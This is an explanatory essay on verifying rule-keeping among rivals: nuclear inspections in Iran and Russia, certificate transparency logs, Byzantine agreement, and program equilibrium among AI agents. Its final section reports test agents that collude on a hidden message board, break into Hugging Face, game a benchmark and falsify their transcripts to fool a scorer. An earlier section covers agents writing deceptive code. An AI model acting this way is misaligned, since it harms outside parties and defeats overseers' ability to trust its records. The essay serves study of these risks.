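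Iran clearly has an interest in keeping others guessing, but its fear has some basis. An air force could use the inspectors' list of uranium locations to choose its targets. A milder version of this problem appears in the cartel models, where information that helps to catch a cheat also helps a rival choose when to strike.

### Why new inspections would not close the gap

If Russia let American inspectors back in, they could count the warheads currently on its missiles. That would be enough to check a limit like New START's, which applied to the number of warheads deployed at any given time. The new count would not depend on whether Russia had 1,560 deployed warheads in the spring of 2024, though that would matter to historians and lawyers.

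Suppose Iran lets inspectors in and shows them 380 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They can measure it as accurately as ever, but Iran says the other 61 kilograms are buried under a collapsed tunnel. If the uranium had disappeared between two monthly visits, with seals and cameras in place, inspectors would have had only a short period and a few exits to investigate. Without that monitoring, it could be under the rubble, in a warehouse or in a hidden centrifuge plant. Grossi has said that the full stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, or about 44 kilograms each, so the missing uranium could be enough for one.

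Small errors therefore matter far more in Iran than in Russia. An extra 15 warheads would put Russia 1 per cent over the limit, and the State Department did not think Russia's possible excess threatened American security. If 10 per cent of Iran's stockpile went unaccounted for, that material could give Iran its first bomb.

Even if all 440.9 kilograms were found, Iran might have produced more. Schiff cites an estimate by Iran Watch, a research project, of what would follow if Iran had built one extra centrifuge for every ten it put into declared sites from February 2021 to May 2025. More than 1,300 advanced machines would then be missing from the accounts, enough for a small secret plant. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less that could feed such a plant. The IAEA has said that it is "not possible to restore" its knowledge of centrifuge production.

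Satellites have helped less than they did with Russian missiles. Images from June 2025 show convoys carrying blue barrels away from Isfahan, but not what was in the barrels or where they ended up. Physical traces sometimes reveal more. After Israel seized an Iranian nuclear archive in 2018, inspectors went to a warehouse at Turquzabad and found man-made uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. Such particles can prove that uranium was in a building, but not how much there was or where it went.

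Schiff proposes building a new baseline, starting with two declarations by Iran. One would cover the centrifuges it has made and moved since February 2021, and the other all nuclear material it has moved or produced since June 2025. Inspectors would check these declarations against workshops, purchase records, transport records and interviews, and would count and tag individual centrifuge parts. A new agreement would name suspect sites in advance, including a deep facility called Pickaxe Mountain, so that Iran could not argue over each visit. Iran would receive sanctions relief in stages as it gave access.

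Even a false declaration would be useful, because it would commit Iran to details that later evidence could contradict. But Schiff expects any reconstruction to remain incomplete. The strikes probably destroyed some records, attackers have killed leading scientists, and Iran seems to have kept each group of specialists ignorant of the others' work. As a result, even a fully honest Iranian government might not be able to account for everything.

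### Are AI agents more like missiles or uranium?

The two cases differ partly because of what the rules count. New START did not count warheads in storage, which are small and movable. A treaty that limited every warhead would have some of the same problems as the inspections in Iran, and the Congressional Research Service expects it would need intrusive verification.

There is a good case that AI resembles the missiles. Training the largest models takes buildings full of chips, with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for a month, they could return and count the chips again. A few undeclared chips would matter about as little as a few extra warheads. Many of an agent's actions also affect someone else who can keep a separate record, as A, B and C did when they rented computers to E.

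But inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them, just as they cannot tell what warheads a silo holds by looking at it from outside. Agents that check one another need to know what the others did, and a past action may leave no trace except a log. After a gap in the record, inspectors could examine the model an agent is running now, but they could not tell from it whether the operator had run a different version the day before, or what the agent had promised to other agents.

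The problem is worse for AI models than for uranium because models can be copied. Weighing a store of uranium will reveal that 20 kilograms are missing, but the accounts still balance after someone copies a model because the original is still there. Even a short gap can be enough. A one-terabyte model can leave a data centre in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, whereas the IAEA considers monthly checks frequent enough for highly enriched uranium.

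The hardware is therefore like the missiles and the agents' conduct is like the uranium, and mutual checking is mostly about conduct. Agents or their owners could depend less on an unbroken record by choosing rules about things that checkers can count again. For example, an inspector can check the rule "Own no more than 100 computers" on any day. If the rule is "Rent no more than 100 computers in a day", only the records can show the next day whether anyone broke it.

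Rules about countable things are cruder, because an agent with 50 computers can do harm while one with 500 does none. New START's negotiators accepted a similar compromise for bombers. In peacetime the bombers carried no nuclear weapons for inspectors to count, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

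## Public logs of web certificates

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, used to control the record of the certificates they issued. Iran similarly kept the recordings made in its own workshops, and E in the opening example kept the log of its own rentals.

When a browser connects to google.com, the site sends a certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to google.com. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) notes that there are hundreds of top-level authorities, each a single point of failure because any of them can vouch for any site. Someone who breaks into a careless authority can therefore impersonate Google, even if Google buys its certificates from a careful one.

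### The break-in at DigiNotar

An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when a routine comparison of its certificates with its office records resumed after a fault. It cancelled the false certificates it could find but did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities, which ENISA criticised in *Operation Black Tulip*.

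DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites. In August someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Google couldn't see that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in Google's name. The fraud came to light on 28 August only because Chrome, Google's browser, ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Chrome warned a Gmail user, who posted the warning on a support forum.

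The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them, so a missing entry did not prove that a certificate had never been issued. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### What browsers now require

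Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that authorities enter every certificate in public logs. All major browsers now support the system, which works like this:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends the contents to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
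3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects any certificate without enough valid timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* asks for two, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and they must come from at least two operators.
5. Monitors download every new entry and warn site owners about certificates they didn't order. Anyone can run a monitor.

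Under these rules, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's false certificates unless they were logged, where Google could see them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling calculate in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that if the logs are run honestly, a false certificate can go unseen for at most twice the promised delay, normally two days in total. The public learned about DigiNotar's false certificates seven weeks after the intruder issued the first one.

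The fourth step also removes a problem from the opening example, where agent B would have lost a month of trade by punishing E. A browser automatically rejects an unlogged certificate, whoever issued it. In December 2025, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reported that within a week 16 authorities had mishandled a routine switch to new logs, and that some or all of the main browsers were rejecting the resulting certificates.

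### How readers can tell that a log has only grown

A log's operator might later want to delete an embarrassing entry. Readers can detect a deletion with hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that the recorders in a data centre would calculate. The hash of a certificate is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different certificates with the same hash.

The operator arranges the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. With four certificates, the tree has three levels:

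| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Top | The root, which is the hash of P and Q together |
| Middle | P, the hash of a and b together; Q, the hash of c and d together |
| Bottom | a, b, c and d, the hashes of certificates 1 to 4 |

If anyone changes certificate 2, b, P and the root all change. The operator regularly signs the root along with the number of entries and the time. This signed record, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to every entry in the log.

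To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator only has to supply d and P. The reader hashes certificate 3 to get c, combines c with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that the result is the signed root. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a billion entries, it contains about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

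A similar proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the operator adds certificates 5 and 6, and R is the hash of their hashes together. The new root is the hash of the old root and R, so a reader who kept the old root needs only R to check it. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four certificates, no value of R would combine with the old root to give the new one. For a billion entries, this proof takes at most 31 hashes. Readers can therefore detect changes to past entries without storing the log themselves.

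### Two versions of one log

In 2013 Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs". The second version of the standard, however, advises treating each log as a trusted third party, because an operator can show different readers different versions of the log.

Suppose the log with four certificates is about to get a fifth. The operator builds two trees, one in which the fifth entry is a false certificate for Google and one in which it is a harmless certificate for a bakery. The operator then shows the first tree to browsers and the second to monitors. Both trees extend the same four entries and pass every proof, so the log looks honest to each reader. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes this kind of attack, which computer scientists call equivocation.

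The operator has to keep the two groups of readers apart forever, because no later tree can extend both versions. If a browser and a monitor ever compare their signed roots for five entries, they will have two contradictory statements, both signed by the operator, which is proof that anyone can check.

At present a dishonest operator could use a simpler method, signing a timestamp for a false certificate and leaving the certificate out of the log. Treitz found no major browser that checks for this by asking logs for proof that a certificate is included. Browsers do not ask because the request would tell the operator which site a person was visiting.

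### Remedies and how far they have come

The most direct remedy is for readers to compare tree heads. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, described three ways to do it, but their draft expired and browsers never adopted it. Browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and many are behind home routers that block incoming connections. *Fortress* (2026) suggests using people's existing links, such as contact lists in messaging apps. Treitz also proves that comparing tree heads can expose a lying operator without showing whether any authority issued a false certificate, since the tree heads don't contain the certificates.

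Browsers instead require timestamps from more than one operator. A false certificate stays hidden only if every operator that signed for it hides the entry. But an attacker can choose which operators to use, and browsers accept only seven or eight. Any two of them could hide a false certificate by conspiring with a certificate authority, so all but one have to be honest.

Chrome also checks whether operators keep their promises. From 2021, users who had chosen its enhanced protection sent Google a sample of the timestamps they received. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to extend the checks to everyone who had not switched off Google's basic protection. To protect privacy, each of these additional users can send at most three reports ever, according to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Thompson, 2024).

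If Chrome checks each connection with probability p, an attacker who uses false certificates on n connections is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, an attack on 300,000 connections, about the scale of the one in Iran, would almost certainly be discovered, but an attack on one dissident who connects 100 times would have only a 1 per cent chance of discovery.

A more ambitious remedy is to use witnesses, independent machines that sign a log's tree head only after checking that it extends every tree head they signed before. They don't evaluate the entries themselves. If browsers accepted only tree heads signed by several witnesses, an operator would have to compromise some of the witnesses to show two versions of the log.

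Requiring more signatures makes the attack harder, but it also makes the log more likely to stop working. If there are five witnesses and browsers require three signatures, two versions of a log need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both. One dishonest witness could then be enough for the attack. If browsers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must sign both versions, but the log stops working whenever two witnesses are offline.

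Most witnesses operate outside the web certificate system. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. The logs it names record software and firmware, and a single Google team is behind the network. According to transparency.dev, the team's own witnesses were running only in development and test versions in spring 2026. Chrome's policy for web certificates does not require witness signatures.

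Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, so Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes a new type of certificate, in which an authority signs one tree head for perhaps millions of certificates. Each site would send browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, so an authority could not issue a certificate without logging it.

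The authority would keep its own log, as E did. But DeBlasio (2026) explains in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* that Chrome also plans to require a signature from a different organisation that keeps a full copy of the log, called a mirror. Since few organisations have had a reason to run logs, Chrome expects the authorities to run mirrors for one another. Commercial rivals would then hold copies of each other's records, which is closer to mutual checking than the present system. The plans are not final, and Google intends to start public use in early 2027.

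### Symantec loses the browsers' trust

The best-known case in which the logs led to action involved Symantec, a security company that was also a certificate authority. Treitz cites it as an example of the logs exposing false certificates. According to gHacks' *Google*, an article about the timetable for Symantec's penalty, someone created certificates in 2015 for five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without their knowledge. Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) reports that in January 2017 Symantec was found to have issued more certificates that the site owners had not requested.

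Google and other browser makers then spent months discussing a penalty in public with Symantec. Google made its final proposal in July, and Gerv (2017), writing for Firefox maker Mozilla, said Mozilla would accept Google's date by default. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that websites needed time to move to other suppliers. In the first steps, recorded in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued by Symantec's old system after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, which were the riskiest. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

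The logs made it hard for Symantec to deny what it had issued, but a few browser makers decided the penalty. They could enforce it because an authority cannot sell certificates that browsers reject. DigiNotar could not put similar pressure on Google or Mozilla. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, while Symantec had almost a year before the first cut-off date. This suggests that larger authorities get more time, although the cases differed in other ways.

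Google was named in false certificates, made the browser that imposed the penalty, and also ran logs. Until April 2022, Chrome required every certificate to appear in at least one Google log, as described in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Treitz concludes that Google in effect still decides which logs count, even for other browsers, because few websites would risk using a certificate that Chrome rejects.

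Google also runs the service that checks the timestamps, and outsiders can't tell whether the service ignored a false certificate or never received it. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the service gives each browser a signed receipt, but nobody has developed this into a full proposal. The logs show that rivals can share a record that none of them can secretly change, but they are weaker evidence that rivals can enforce rules when none of them is more powerful than the rest.

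### How many liars a group can tolerate

Computer scientists studied equivocation before the web existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. The lieutenants can tell each other what they heard, but one of the three may be a traitor. Honest lieutenants must all take the same action, and they must obey the commander if he is honest.

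Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports that the order was "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant can't tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is honest. But if the commander did give two orders, the second lieutenant heard "retreat", can't tell who is lying either, and has to retreat. The two honest lieutenants then do opposite things, and further discussion doesn't help. A browser and a monitor would be in this position if a log's operator gave them unsigned statements.

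With a third lieutenant, the group can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the two honest ones still have two true versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so tolerating two liars requires seven members.

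Signatures remove this limit. The second lieutenant can now show the first a signed order to retreat, which only the commander could have written. Both then see that the commander signed conflicting orders, so they follow the default they agreed on beforehand. This works with any number of traitors, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

On the internet, messages can arrive late, and a silent machine may be dishonest, broken or merely slow. This matters for services that keep the same data on several machines, such as a bank's list of payments. Suppose that such a service has N machines, of which up to f may fail or lie. It can't wait for more than N − f of them to reply, because the others may never do so. Any two groups of N − f machines have at least N − 2f members in common. If those members could all be liars, they could confirm one payment to the first group and a conflicting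 payment to the second. The overlap must therefore contain at least one honest machine:

N − 2f ≥ f + 1, so N ≥ 3f + 1

This is the same trade-off as with the five witnesses. The service needs 3f + 1 machines even if every message is signed.

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, found a way to manage with fewer. Each machine gets a small trusted component that writes its statements into numbered slots, signs them and never overwrites a slot. A machine that has told one group "payment 17 goes to Alice" can't tell another group "payment 17 goes to Bob", because slot 17 is already full. Even a dishonest machine now has to give both groups the same answer, so the overlap needs only one member of any kind:

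N − 2f ≥ 1, so N ≥ 2f + 1

To tolerate one liar, the service now needs three machines instead of four, and to tolerate ten it needs 21 instead of 31. This quantifies the weak form of the claim about shared records, at least for this kind of service. Machines can agree without a memory that prevents equivocation, but they need f more machines to tolerate f liars. The saving depends on everyone trusting the component. Rival states would hesitate to trust one that either had built, which is why Simmons's seismic stations used three separate signing devices.

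### Machines that audit each other

Often it is enough to catch a lie afterwards and prove it to everyone else, which takes fewer honest machines. *PeerReview* (2007), by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes a system that does this without a central log or a trusted component. Each machine keeps its own log of every message it sends and receives. With each message, it sends a signed hash that commits it to its whole log up to that point. Other machines act as its witnesses, collecting these hashes from every machine it has dealt with and comparing them with its log.

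In the opening example, E rented 50 computers from B but later showed a log that listed 35. Under PeerReview, B would hold a hash that E signed at the time of the deal, covering an entry for 50. A witness that recalculated the hash from E's altered log would get a different result and could show everyone the mismatch. If E kept one log for B and another for the other agents, the witnesses would find the contradiction when they compared E's signed hashes. If E refused to hand over a log, the others would treat it as a suspect until it did. B could not frame E, because only E can sign E's hashes.

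E still holds the record but can no longer rewrite it without leaving proof. The system needs just one honest witness for each machine, and the witnesses can be ordinary members of the group. It is therefore a better model of checking among equals than the web's certificate logs, although Haeberlen and colleagues leave the members to decide what to do about a machine it exposes.

Its witnesses check the hashes, and they also feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the machine's software to see whether it produces the same outputs. This suits a file server, one of the systems Haeberlen and colleagues tested, because the same inputs always give the same result. No reference copy exists for an AI agent that is supposed to use good judgement, but witnesses could still add up the entries in E's log to check a simple rule such as the limit of 100 computers.

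PeerReview also can't detect conduct that no honest machine observes. If B and C had agreed to leave their rentals to E unrecorded, the witnesses would have found a valid log with a total of 60.

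## Programs that read each other's code before acting

PeerReview's witnesses find out what a machine did only after it has acted. If agents could find out beforehand what another agent was going to do, they might not need its history. A program can give other agents its code to inspect, which people can't do with their minds.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two players who face the prisoner's dilemma only once, so neither can threaten to retaliate later. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Tennenholtz has both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

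With the payoffs used earlier, both players earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match, so both cooperate and earn 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

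Tennenholtz extends the result to any game with any number of players. Players can reach any outcome they could produce by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Some of these outcomes favour one player. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The two programs could have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player would earn 1.2 on average and the second 2.4. The first would still accept because it would otherwise get 1.

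Program equilibrium is another counterexample to the strong claim that agents can't restrain each other without a shared record of conduct, because its players have no past. But they do need accurate copies of each other's code.

### Programs that tolerate small differences

The equilibrium breaks if one programmer types an extra space or words the same rule differently, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

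Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circle. According to the theorem, if a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

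1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find it and would therefore cooperate.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. Anyone can prove this much by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is then provable. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The programs can be in different programming languages. As long as the logic they use proves only true statements, neither will cooperate with a defector. Andrew Critch later showed that the method also works for programs that stop after checking all proofs up to some length, if that length is large enough. One weakness is that the program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues' second program, PrudentBot, exploits such opponents because it cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program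 that always defects.

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way out. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each run either ends the chain or starts one more simulation. If N is the expected number of simulations, then

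N = (1 − ε) × (1 + N), so N = (1 − ε)/ε

That is nine simulations for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

Against this program with ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 but raises the probability that the program cooperates by 1 − ε. The program's cooperation adds 2 to the opponent's payoff, so the opponent does at least as well by cooperating only if ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of 2/3 for payoffs that reward cooperation a little more. He also proves that the simulating program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, though PrudentBot needs a small adjustment. The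 program that checks for exact copies doesn't achieve cooperation with any of them.

With three players, each run may start two more simulations instead of one. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 on average, so the tenth level alone would contain about 357 simulations, and the process might never stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then reach essentially every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based program can do so without the shared sequence. Here too, a signal that everyone sees is useful, even though it contains no information about conduct.

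### Commitments in general

A program that other players can read is one kind of commitment device. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) define such devices broadly enough to include a lawyer known to be tough or a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. They prove that for any two-player game there is a set of devices whose equilibria cover every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. These outcomes include ones that require coordination, such as a fair lottery over which player gives way. Either player can also choose a move without committing.

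The theorem requires devices that always produce a definite result. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper or a legal body should reject such advertisements, so even in their example someone has to check the commitments. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

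Players often know things that others don't. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extended the theorem to such games, but only for outcomes in which no player gains by misrepresenting what it knows. This condition excludes many good bargains. If a computer costs its owner 4 to provide and is worth 6 to a customer, a price of 5 would suit both. But the owner has a reason to claim that the cost is 5.90, and the customer has a reason to claim that the value is 4.10, so they may not reach a deal.

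In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let devices disclose private information conditionally. In the example, the owner's program could offer to reveal the true cost if the customer's program reveals the true value and accepts the midpoint. Neither side then risks revealing its information to a partner that will exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give cases in which an efficient outcome is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure alone. The customer still needs a way to confirm that the cost is really 4, and the evidence is probably in the owner's accounts.

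### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Suppose agent E, which broke the limit of 100 rented computers a day in the opening example, publishes a program that can never rent more than 100. A, B, C and D read it and find no mistakes, but they still don't know whether E's company runs this program or another one. The company could also show B one version and C another, as a dishonest operator can do with a certificate log.

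In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer removes this doubt because it receives the programs and runs them. Even there, he notes, the computer only works out which moves the players have chosen and need not carry them out. If the agents run on their owners' machines, B would need other evidence. If it had a record of the requests E received, B could run the published program on the same requests and compare the results with E's, much as PeerReview's witnesses do.

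The program must also stay the same after it is inspected. An inspection on Monday doesn't show what will run on Tuesday, so B would need something like the seals nuclear inspectors leave on a uranium store, for example a signed entry in an append-only log for every update. If E rents 100 computers a day, one at a time, and its company updates the program once a month, that log has one entry for about every 3,000 rentals. Commitment can therefore make the record much shorter, but a missing entry is also more serious, because one hidden update can affect every later rental.

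The hardest condition to check is that E's company doesn't act through anything else. It could run the published program honestly and have a second agent rent another 60 computers under a different name. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar problem, which is that an agent may change something in its surroundings before it redesigns itself to be easy to read. B could demand that the company use all its spare computing power on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which would leave none for a second agent. But B would first have to know how much computing power the company has, which brings back the problem of undeclared data centres.

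Companies may also refuse to publish their code at all. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and Oesterheld points out that trading firms don't want competitors to know how their software works.

### Why reading a neural network is not enough

E's published program is easy to read because it contains a line that stops at 100. A language model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares understanding a model to understanding the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped the worm's 302 neurons, but after years of work they still can't explain most of what it does. Cooper and colleagues also expect that proving anything about a large neural network's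 output may be difficult or impossible.

Simulation avoids part of this difficulty, because B can run a network without understanding it. But a model's response depends on more than its weights. B would also need the model's instructions, its memory, the results its tools return and often the outcome of chance, all as they will be at the moment of the real decision. The programs in Cooper and colleagues' design can't tell whether they are inside a simulation, but a capable agent might, for example by noticing that its usual customers are missing.

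Testing a copy can miss violations even when the tests cover many cases. Suppose E's model breaks the rule once in 1,000 deals on average and B tests a copy on 300. B has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no violation, yet at 100 deals a day E would break the rule about once every ten days. If the model breaks the rule only when a particular customer appears, B may never include that customer in its tests.

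*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also suggests that the agents could jointly build a more capable system to inspect them all. If they all watched the construction, no single agent could easily bias it. The system might use more resources than the agents would gain from trusting each other, and it would be a kind of overseer even if it only checked promises and punished nobody.

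### Experiments with language models

Language models can read ordinary programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a range of models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

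Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs in succession and could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, so open code did not guarantee that honest agents would prevail.

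The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents switched to simple rules based on past moves, such as repeating the opponent's last move. They found the record of moves more convenient to use during play, even though they still had perfect access to each other's code between rounds. The experiment used short programs that were certain to run as written, so it doesn't test whether agents can predict each other from their weights.

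Agents usually know less about each other than this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model programs that get only a hint about their opponent, such as which group of programs it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation increased as the hints became more informative. They consider this a danger because agents that are supposed to check each other would cooperate by keeping quiet. Readable code can help conspirators trust each other, just as published prices helped the Danish concrete firms.

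### Deposits, software contracts and trusted hardware

Agents that can't read each other's intentions can put something at stake instead. E's company could pay a deposit that it loses if E rents more than 100 computers. If E gains 1 by breaking the rule and the others can prove half of all violations, the deposit must be at least 2 to deter E. Taking the deposit would also let B punish E without losing a month of trade, as it would have in the opening example. But someone has to decide whether E broke the limit, and if the money goes to the accuser, B has a reason to invent violations.

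A software contract can hold the deposit and pay it out automatically. Such contracts run on networks like Ethereum, where many machines keep the same ledger and run the same code. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) cites them as a real setting for program equilibrium, since one contract can inspect another. The published code is also the code that runs, although some contracts let their owners replace parts of it. A contract can use only information on the ledger. If E rents computers elsewhere, somebody has to report how many, and the contract will act on the report even if it is false.

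Trusted hardware can help B check which program E is running. B sends E's computer a random number. A protected chip in that computer calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it together with B's number, which prevents E from reusing an old answer. B then compares the fingerprint with that of the published program. For a language model, this can show which weights the machine has loaded, but not how the model will behave or what the company's other computers are doing. B must also trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken the protection on several such chips.

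| Device | What someone must establish before the penalty | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | E rented more than 100 computers | An arbitrator, from the sellers' books or a shared list |
| Software contract | The ledger, or a report from outside, shows more than 100 rentals | The machines that keep the ledger, or whoever sends the report |
| Trusted hardware | E's machine loaded a different program, or can't show which one it loaded | The chip and its maker; the other agents then refuse to deal |

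### When the rule is built into the channel

Defenders of commitment can reply that these devices need so much evidence only because E can break the rule first. Suppose the five companies route every rental through one exchange, which refuses E's request for a 101st computer. Nobody then has to read E's code, prove a violation or decide on a penalty. The exchange has to keep a count of the computers E has rented that day and can delete it at midnight.

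This reply is right wherever agents can get what they want only through the channel and the channel can detect a violation at the moment of the request. A payment ledger can stop an agent from spending money it doesn't have, and browsers already reject certificates without the required timestamps. In such cases, commitment can replace most of the history that agents would otherwise keep on each other. Agents must still trust whoever runs the channel, because if E's company ran the exchange, it could miscount. A later section examines this problem in a simulated town with an honest or dishonest host.

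Many rules can't be enforced through a channel. The exchange can count computers, but it can't detect whether E uses them to design a medicine or to break into a bank. It can't stop two agents from privately agreeing to raise their prices. And if E's company buys 60 computers outright, the exchange receives no request it could refuse.

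## OpenAI's agents and their altered transcripts, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another and set up a shared message board. Some learned to falsify their own transcripts, the main evidence of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

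The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages on a server that supplied all the agents with software. More than 50 agents joined in within hours. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

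The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. Submitting it would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they put most of their effort into deceiving a scorer that didn't exist. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in all.

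The agents expected someone to read the transcripts, and this restrained them a little. Some warned newcomers not to look at the code for their own task, since the scorer might notice. But the expectation also gave the agents a reason to tamper with the transcripts.

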